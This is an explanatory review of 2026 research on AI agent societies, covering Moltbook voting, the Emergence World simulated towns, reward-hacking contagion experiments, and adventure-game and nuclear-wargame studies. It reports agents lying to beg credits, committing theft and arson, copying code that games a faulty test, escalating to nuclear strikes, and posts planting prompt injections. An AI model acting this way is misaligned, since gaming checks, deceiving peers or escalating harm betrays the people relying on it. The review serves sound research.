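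Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source agent software. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins by installing instructions from Moltbook. These tell it to fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals and follow it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Owners can also describe their agent's personality in a separate file.

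Within days, the site had posts about machine consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism with crustacean symbols, and manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity" and that a related cryptocurrency rose 1,800%. People shared screenshots that seemed to show machines becoming conscious, so the famous posts did not represent the site well. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the largest category of posts in the first days was socializing, such as greetings and check-ins, at 32%.

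### What an upvote can change

Unlike ratings in RLHF, upvotes on Moltbook don't retrain any model. A vote only adds one to a count on a website, and the agent runs on the same model afterwards. Votes can still affect behavior in other ways:

- An agent may read that one of its posts did well, or save a note about it, and write more like it.
- An owner may notice what gets attention, then rewrite the agent's personality or tell it what to post.
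- The site may show popular posts to more agents, much as X's ranking does for people, and those agents may imitate them.

Studies disagree about whether agents can remember their scores. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents have no persistent memory between sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists memory among the site's distinguishing features. Each claim may be true of some agents. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) notes that outside researchers generally don't know which model, prompt or memory system an account uses.

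Posts could also influence future models if developers collect them as training data. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Moltbook Files* by fine-tuning a language model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. But the score fell almost as far, to 21.4%, when they used the same number of Reddit posts, so most of the drop had little to do with AI authorship. They included posts regardless of votes, so the experiment doesn't show what training only on popular posts would do.

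### Whether agents follow the votes

Two studies from February 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether votes change agents' behavior. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MoltNet* that agents post more after their most upvoted post and drift away from their stated personas. Li, Li and Zhou report that agents don't adapt to votes at all. Both teams used the same program to measure how similar two texts are in meaning, but made very different comparisons.

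| | Feng and colleagues | Li, Li and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,214 with a stated persona and at least three posts | Those with enough posts to compare one group of about ten with the next |
| Measure | Similarity of posts to the persona, before and after the most upvoted post | Whether the next group moves toward the last group's best-scoring posts and away from its worst |
| Baseline | None | The same posts with their scores shuffled |
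| Result | Similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256 | Same as with shuffled scores |

The missing baseline matters because agents may drift from their personas whether or not anyone upvotes them. Feng and colleagues' data suggest this. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, regardless of votes.

Many agents also start with an introduction, which naturally resembles a persona. Suppose an agent's introduction has a similarity to its persona of 0.60 and its next nine posts all have 0.25. If the fifth post gets the most upvotes, the average similarity is about 0.34 before that post and 0.25 after it. This is close to the drop Feng and colleagues found, even though votes had no effect on this agent.

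Spam could have the same effect. About 57% of the posts in the MoltNet data are automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, and most of these appeared on a single day, February 9. Unless the researchers removed these messages, an agent that started posting them would seem to abandon its persona, regardless of how its earlier posts had scored.

The evidence that success makes agents post more is also weak. Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The average was about 60% for the agents with the most karma, but only about 35% for those with around 5 karma. If the top post were equally likely to be any of an agent's posts, the average share would be a third for agents with three posts and just under half for agents with many. The 60% is higher than chance, but high-karma agents may have written their most upvoted posts early,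 when fewer posts competed for attention.

Li, Li and Zhou's study is the better test because of its shuffled baseline, but it could have missed a real effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts get no upvotes. If nearly all of an agent's last ten posts scored zero, choosing the best three and worst three is mostly arbitrary, so shuffling the scores changes little. The test also requires about 20 posts per agent, while the average agent in the MoltNet data wrote 7. And it compares topics and wording, so it might not detect an agent that kept making the same complaint but became more extreme.

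The two results are compatible, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving toward what was popular, for example if its owner gives it a new job. Feng and colleagues could test whether upvotes cause the drop in similarity by treating a random post from each agent as the peak and measuring the drop again. If similarity fell just as much, upvotes would not be the cause.

Instructions had clearer effects than votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after changes to the site's instruction files. Limits on new agents cut their first-day actions by 88%. Daily posts fell by 48% after a new checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". These comparisons have no control group, and other things changed on the site at the same time, but the effects are large. The checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of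 comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

### Which posts win votes

Even if votes changed agents' behavior, they would encourage disruption only if disruptive posts got more upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes on Moltbook carry almost no information about quality. Across 1.3 million posts, upvotes had a correlation of 0.06 with post length and 0.02 with links. Length and links are crude measures of quality, but karma looks just as arbitrary. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts.

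*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) interprets karma as a sign of trust because its correlation with an agent's number of followers was 0.43. The sample had only 3,050 posts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 in a much larger sample.

The best evidence that dramatic posts win upvotes comes from Jiang and colleagues, who studied 44,411 posts from before February 1. The most upvoted was "A Message from Shellraiser", which presents participation in the site as loyalty and submission to a leader. Others in the top ten announced the coronation of a rival called KingMolt, promoted cryptocurrencies, or declared "We Did Not Come Here to Obey". Seven of the ten were also among the ten most downvoted, though Shellraiser's post received 316,857 upvotes and only 1,294 downvotes. Agents did reject some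 unsafe behavior, giving mostly downvotes to a post that dared them to run an outside command on their owners' computers.

A top-ten list can't show whether disruptive posts usually get more votes than others, and Jiang and colleagues didn't compare votes across their five levels of toxicity. That comparison would come closest to measuring the covariance in the Price equation. The early vote counts are also doubtful, because automated voting may have inflated them. The highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data is 7,858, and the highest in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, is 8,014.

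Zerhoudi and colleagues also identified the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Together these accounts had 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, so voting didn't punish them. Agents rarely downvote anything, though, so this ratio doesn't show that voting rewarded them. By the paper's figures, these accounts earned roughly 0.3 upvotes per post or comment, compared with about 0.9 across all accounts. This comparison is also uncertain, because comments earn far fewer upvotes than posts and the ten accounts may have written mostly comments.

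Provocation seems to attract comments more reliably than upvotes. Posts by agents with negative karma drew an average of 63 comments, well above the norm for the site. A karma system that counted comments might therefore reward provocation, as X can by giving weight to replies.

Studies give very different estimates of how much hostile content there was for upvotes to reward. Brach and colleagues found that anger was the main emotion in only 0.03% of posts, while Jiang and colleagues classed about 19% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Jiang and colleagues' category is much broader, and a few accounts can dominate it. One agent posted 4,535 nearly identical messages with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans".

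### Who wrote the posts

A dramatic Moltbook post may be poor evidence about AI agents, because a person could easily have dictated it. Owners could tell their agents what to write, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Ning Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that several viral screenshots were either linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

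Ning Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows the site's schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena, such as the new religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

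A 44-hour shutdown provided some evidence for this method. When the site reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall.

But irregular timing doesn't always mean a person is involved. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the site shortened its checking interval from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, during Ning Li's study. Suppose an agent followed both schedules perfectly, with five gaps of four hours and then 45 gaps of half an hour. Its gaps would average 0.85 hours with a standard deviation of 1.05 hours. The ratio of the standard deviation to the average would be 1.24, so the method would class the agent as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts they examined, even though these accounts posted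 or commented too rapidly for a person. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high.

Duplicated accounts are another problem because they let one person's preferences count many times in the votes. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. In Ning Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before the site intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had only one agent each. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have created many of them.

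Engagement may still have made dramatic posts more common by influencing the agents' owners. An owner who learns that posts about awakening get attention might prompt an agent to write more of them, without changing how the agent would behave on its own. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) labeled one of 150 topics on the site as agents observing sentience to seek karma. That label is the researchers' interpretation of keywords and sample posts, so it doesn't show whether agents or their owners wanted the karma.

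### Later data and a better test

Data from Moltbook can show which posts won votes and how a large group of agents behaved under weak rules, but they haven't shown that votes made any agent more disruptive. Later datasets are much larger but mostly contain the same kind of data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyzes over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and finds that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of a discussion, which is another reason not to treat votes and comments as the same kind of engagement.

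*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* reports more serious conduct than manifestos, including 50,926 posts with signs of schemes to inflate a cryptocurrency's price before selling it. Another 9,247 posts contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads them. A hijacked agent could do real damage because many of the agents can run commands or spend money. But fraud can make money without upvotes, so these posts aren't evidence that rewarding engagement encouraged them.

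Researchers also know little about how agents respond to the posts a site recommends to them. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (June 2026) reported no known earlier research on AI agents as readers of recommended content.

Researchers could run a controlled experiment on the live site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes four parallel experiments there that varied agents' personalities, models and guardrails. A new experiment could keep all of these fixed, prevent owners from rewriting the prompts, and show some copies of an agent their real scores and others shuffled ones. Researchers could then count each group's attempted scams, leaked passwords and unsafe commands.

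## Emergence World, a simulated town run by AI agents

On Moltbook, a dramatic post might come from an agent or from its owner. The agents described in *Emergence World*, a May 2026 post by Emergence AI, had no owners. The start-up, which develops AI agents for businesses, ran five copies of a simulated town where ten agents lived for up to 15 days with nobody directing them.

The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in all five towns, and only the language model differed. In four towns, all ten agents used a single model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models.

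*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's full paper on the experiment, explains how the agents survived. They lost energy constantly and died if their energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could win more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on the grants. It could also ask for credits or steal them. More than 120 tools let agents talk, write blog posts, propose laws, punch one another and set buildings on fire.

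### Five towns, five outcomes

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5-mini's agents neglected to keep themselves alive, so their low crime count isn't a sign of order. The totals also cover very different lengths of time. Gemini's agents each committed about 4.6 crimes per day. Grok's agents had the same rate if they all lived for four days, and a higher one if some died sooner. Crimes made up a slightly larger share of all actions in the Gemini town (5.3%) than in the Grok town (4.6%).

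The crimes were mainly punches, thefts and arson. Lying didn't count as a crime, and the Claude town had the most of it. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against town records and confirmed 18 cases of deception there, compared with 5 in the Gemini town. Typically, an agent begged for credits and falsely said it had none. The comparison is rough because one lie told to five neighbors counted as five cases.

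All these figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI ran each version several times and reports that the broad pattern held, but it doesn't say how much the numbers varied. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town instead of 352, without explaining the difference. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), a Fortune article whose headline called Claude the safest, doesn't mention that the figures come from single runs.

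### The claim about creativity

In its post, Emergence AI describes a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability, because Gemini's town had the "most conceptually rich social output" and was also the most violent. The company suggests that agents optimized for creativity and adaptability may be "structurally predisposed to behavioral instability". It also says in the post that it isn't making causal claims about the models, and the full paper doesn't mention the trade-off.

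The company doesn't seem to have measured conceptual richness, since the post gives no score for it. Akkil and colleagues call the Gemini agents' conversations "philosophically dense", but this is their own description. They also chose the town's overall label, "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", because the agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the town's events.

The paper does count some things that might go along with creativity:

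| Town | Public posts | Standard tools used by at least three agents | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 281 | 76.9% | 12 |
| Mixed | 360 | 82.1% | 15 |
| Grok | 18 | 56.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 21.4% | 0 |
| Claude | 249 | 72.6% | 32 |

Gemini's town doesn't come first on any of these. Claude's agents wrote 89% as many posts as Gemini's and committed no crimes, while Grok's agents wrote very little and were about as violent as Gemini's. In the mixed town, Lovely, a Claude agent that committed no crimes, wrote one of the most inventive pieces. Lovely analyzed 2,110 logged actions for a relationship between aggression and scientific output, and published four predictions to check later.

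None of this refutes the claim, since a town could produce hundreds of dull posts. There is even a little evidence for it, as the peaceful Claude town may have been conformist. Its agents voted for proposals 98% of the time and used only 5 of the 20 available relationship labels, compared with 9 in the Gemini town.

But five towns are too few to establish a trade-off. If richness and violence were unrelated, the same town would still come first on both about one time in five. The models also differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could affect both richness and violence. For example, safety training might make a model blander and more peaceful without either causing the other. Differences in activity could also explain the pattern, because agents that do very little, like GPT-5-mini's, write few posts and commit few crimes.

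### What the prompts encouraged

The agents in these towns were not trained to be interesting, but they were instructed to keep up a score called Influence, which was the closest thing to a reward for being interesting. They could do so with good blog posts and successful proposals, or by asserting "social dominance" through acts such as hugging, flirting, intimidating and punching. Physical violence was criminal under the same instructions.

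The town also gave agents tools for committing crimes. The arson tool's description called it an extreme criminal act, to use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas. The experiment therefore shows which models used the crime tools they were given, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would invent crimes without them.

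In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) provide some evidence on what these prompts did. Emergence AI hasn't released the town's program, so they rebuilt a smaller version from the published prompts and logs and ran every agent on a newer Grok model. In three runs with identical rules, each lasting three simulated days, the agents committed 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Most agents died in the two runs with fewer crimes. With that much variation, one representative run is a weak basis for comparing towns.

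In a second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made crime more profitable and then, in some runs, switched off the effects of Influence. Switching them off made no clear difference to crime, which fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

An agent's role seemed to matter much more. An agent named Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes in that study. Anchor's title is conflict mediator, but its instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", using methods that include "physical confrontations". Those instructions are close to an order to be dramatic, so Anchor's crimes suggest that asking an agent for drama can produce violence. The model still matters, because in Emergence AI's Claude town, Anchor had the same instructions and committed no crimes. One of its first acts there was to propose a law that public research claims must be testable.

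### Claude's crimes in the mixed town

Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. It concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

According to the full paper, two of the ten agents in the mixed town ran on Claude, and only one of them, Kade, broke the rules. In 4,122 actions, Kade threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, once and stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library twice.

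This looks more like retaliation than a new norm, because Kade acted only against the agent that had attacked it. Kade robbing agents that had done nothing to it would be better evidence of a learned norm. No agent in the Claude town burned down a home, so the experiment can't show how Claude agents would have responded to the same provocation from one another.

Mixing the models also seems to have made some agents behave better. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. This comparison is uneven too, because Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one, where Gemini played Anchor, for example.

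### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the influence of peers with proper controls. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

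Agents working in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Those two comparisons may overstate the influence of peers, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record. With GPT-4.1, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, it rose from 17% to 58%.

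Vaid also kept the cheat the same and changed only the record of whether it had been accepted. When the cheat was labeled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added one line to say that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% did. So a sign of approval can change what agents do without any retraining, which makes it more plausible that upvotes could too. But many agents copied even rejected cheats, probably because they could see a working method in the code.

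Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This doesn't contradict Kade's behavior, because copying a shortcut differs from taking revenge and the two experiments used different Claude models. It also doesn't show that Claude models in general resist peer influence, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

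Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved programming. They are good evidence that bad behavior can spread through a group of agents, but they don't test whether rewarding agents for being interesting would start that behavior.

### How to test the claim

A proper test of the trade-off would use the same model in every town and vary only whether agents are rewarded for interesting conduct. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers need to be able to adjust one property of an agent society at a time.

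*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for testing how a stated goal affects agents' behavior. Five small language models had to earn energy to stay active, and the main difference between conditions was whether they were told to maximize their own energy or the group's. With the shared goal, agents began donating energy to revive others. In one version, agents could also sabotage one another using little energy, but they rarely did, so agents under pressure don't always use a destructive tool when they have one.

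Hansen and colleagues changed an instruction, but the trade-off concerns what agents are optimized for, so testing it would require training. One version of a model would train in practice towns where a judge reads each agent's log at the end of the day and scores how interesting it was. A second version would get the same amount of training for finishing errands, and a third would get none.

Researchers would then stop the training, put ten copies of each version in new towns, and count crimes, deaths and lies. People would rate the creativity of the agents' writing without knowing which version wrote it. If crime rose only in the version rewarded for being interesting, that reward would be the likely cause.

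The best model to test would be one that commits a few crimes, because the reward can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. Removing Anchor's instructions and the Influence gained by punching would also help. A reward for interest might simply make agents act on these more eagerly, even though they would be the same in every town.

The test would also need many towns, because agents in the same town influence one another and don't count as independent results. If crime varied as much as in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' first three runs, researchers would need roughly 35 towns of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in crime. This estimate is crude because it rests on only three runs, but it is far more than the one run per town that Emergence AI published.

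An easier first step would be to use the logs that Emergence AI has already released. Judges could score how interesting each agent's day was, and researchers could check whether days with crimes scored higher than other days in the same town. Comparing days within one town would keep the model constant. The result would estimate the covariance in the Price equation and show whether judges find crime interesting, but not how much training on their scores would change an agent.

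## Story games and simulated nuclear crises

An agent might start a war because training rewarded drama, or because war seems to come next in the story it is acting out. Language models learn from thrillers and Cold War histories, and researchers often test them in scenarios that resemble both. Studies using adventure games and simulated nuclear crises help show how strong the second influence is. They did not reward drama, so, like the crimes in the simulated towns, they provide a baseline rather than a test of such a reward.

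### Harm in adventure games

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text games that people wrote for entertainment. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list and moves to the next scene. A given choice always leads to the same scene, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, so researchers can judge the choice by that scene's labels.

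The benchmark has 134 games, and its labels cover three kinds of conduct:

- **Ethical violations:** thirteen types, including killing, stealing and deception.
- **Power:** money, physical energy, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.
- **Disutility:** scenes in which the player's actions leave other characters worse off.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several kinds of agent on ten of the games, which they selected for the range of misconduct the games allow. The table shows points as a percentage of the points available. In the other columns, 100 is the average for an agent that picks actions at random.

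| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 81 | 107 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |
| Trained on points, then half steered | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
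| Trained on points, then fully steered | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Guided by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

The agents trained on points committed 62% more violations per playthrough than the random agent. This doesn't prove that the games rewarded harm, because an agent can also commit more violations by playing longer. If one scene in ten involves a violation, an agent that lasts 60 scenes instead of 40 commits 50% more violations without behaving any worse in each scene.

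Some agents were trained with a penalty for harm. A second model estimated how harmful each action was, and the program lowered the value of the worst ones. This removed about 90% of the extra violations and reduced scores by only 7%, so most of the harm was unnecessary for a high score.

The language model agents ran on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They earned barely more points than the random agent and may simply have played badly, so their results are a poor guide to current models.

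The agent in the last row consulted the true labels to avoid killing, but still killed 30% as often as the random agent. Some of this killing may be part of the plot whatever the player does, because many scenes offer no decision.

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method steers a trained agent without retraining it. A classifier estimates which actions involve a behavior such as killing, and the method mixes action probabilities based on those estimates with the agent's. If the agent's probability of killing is 90% and the classifier-based probability is 10%, an equal mix gives 50%.

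Equal mixing brought violations down to the random agent's level but reduced the agents' points by almost half. Agents fully steered away from killing killed half as much as the random agent and earned no more points than it did. Steering away from killing also tended to coincide with more deception, probably because lying is often the milder option in these games.

### Wargames with older models

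Agents can provoke one another in wargames. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of a model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers told the agents that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation.

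The table shows what share of actions were of each kind in games that began without a conflict. The escalation score is the average of the countries' total points for the day, with each action worth from −2 points for a peaceful one to 60 for a nuclear one.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
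| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or please human raters. The other four models had gone through RLHF. The base model took about 20 nuclear actions per game, compared with about one for GPT-3.5, and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher escalation score because its many milder hostile acts added up. Comparing average scores can therefore obscure the most important difference, which is how often each model took nuclear actions.

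*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated such teams. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

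Some of the differences were toward restraint, as all three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon handle targeting. The study gives some support to the worry that models are more aggressive than people, but whether they are depends on the model and the action.

### A ladder with 30 steps

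*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) staged 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

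The actions form a ladder adapted from the work of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. The models received descriptions of the steps but not their numbers.

| Part of the ladder | Steps | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic concession |
| Return to the start line | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
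| Non-nuclear pressure and war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Sanctions, border raids, general mobilization |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | A warning, a test explosion, a strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | An attack on a homeland base, a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centers |

The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had crossed the 450 threshold. Any nuclear action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

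The next table shows how often each model reached four of the levels. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125 or higher) | Nuclear use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

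The nuclear-use column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it also counts threats against cities, which rank above a limited strike. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times by accident, after it had chosen steps 725 and 950. Gemini chose strategic war once, on the fourth turn of a crisis.

No model chose any of the eight de-escalation steps. The most peaceful action taken was the return to the start line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also explain the pattern, since a side lost territory if it conceded while its rival pressed on.

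### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table shows the average step each model chose and its wins against the other models.

| Model | Average step, no deadline | Average step, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
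| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |

The deadline hardly changed how severely Claude and Gemini acted on average. GPT-5.2 reached step 450 in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of them with one. But its average severity rose only to about the level of its rivals, so the deadline seems to have removed an unusual restraint rather than made the model unusually aggressive.

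The games with deadlines also had different stories. The games without deadlines were about wavering allies and rising powers. One game with a deadline begins with reports that the enemy may launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, and describes hesitation as "total annihilation". In another, losing means the government is overthrown and its leaders are imprisoned or executed. A nuclear strike may look like the expected next move in such a story, even without a deadline.

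The least dramatic of the deadline crises is a race for mining rights, in which the side with more territory after 15 turns wins everything. GPT-5.2 still went as high as 450 in one of these games and 725 in another, which suggests that the deadline itself had an effect. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike story that had no enforced deadline, but gives no figures for them.

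### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A multiple-choice test makes it easier to change one thing at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 short scenarios, repeating every version of each question five times. In 76 of the scenarios, the models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They faced no opponent and had no territory to win.

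The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, compared with 40% if they had picked at random. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. In the scenarios about whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

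These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. If a model had a 20% chance of choosing a nuclear option each turn, it would do so at least once in 91% of 11-turn games, the average length of Payne's games with deadlines. The difference in counting explains less of the gap in nuclear use, which at 2% per turn would occur in only 20% of such games. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so at least for that model, something about the longer games probably encouraged more extreme choices. Possible causes include an opponent that responds, a score to win and a deadline.

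In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, models also often answered the same question differently when asked again. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run can therefore be misleading, as with the simulated towns.

### Stories and characters

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may favor escalation because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. They did not test this. Payne similarly notes that the Cold War literature in the training data often treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

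The best evidence that background knowledge matters is that the models responded differently when only the country's name changed. Across the eight models, Jensen and colleagues found nuclear options in 31% of responses when the country was North Korea, compared with about 10% when it was the United States. The models may have learned this difference from fiction or news coverage, or they may have been applying information about each country's real policy. In a sample of responses for China, for example, a quarter cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

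The effect of assigned characters is less certain. Payne's profile of one leader lists the traits "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic, ambitious" and a style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", described its own "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool it used deliberately, so some of its apparent personality came from the script. But according to Payne, every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive behavior in each role.

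In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the simulated teams did. A character description may change how a model talks more than how it acts, although in the simulated town a direct instruction to create conflict seemed to have a large effect.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partially repeated Rivera and colleagues' wargame. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score from 6.4 to 3.3. If escalation were simply the most likely way for the story to continue, lowering the temperature should have increased it. Many of the more severe actions were apparently unlikely choices that random sampling sometimes produced. But Elbaum and Panter tested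 only one small model, Mistral 7B, and it still escalated somewhat at the lowest setting.

A fictional setting can even make a model more cautious. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between doing something harmful and losing a goal they had assigned to it. The model was more likely to refuse the harmful action when the same choice appeared in an invented scenario with characters and background.

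### Goals and instructions

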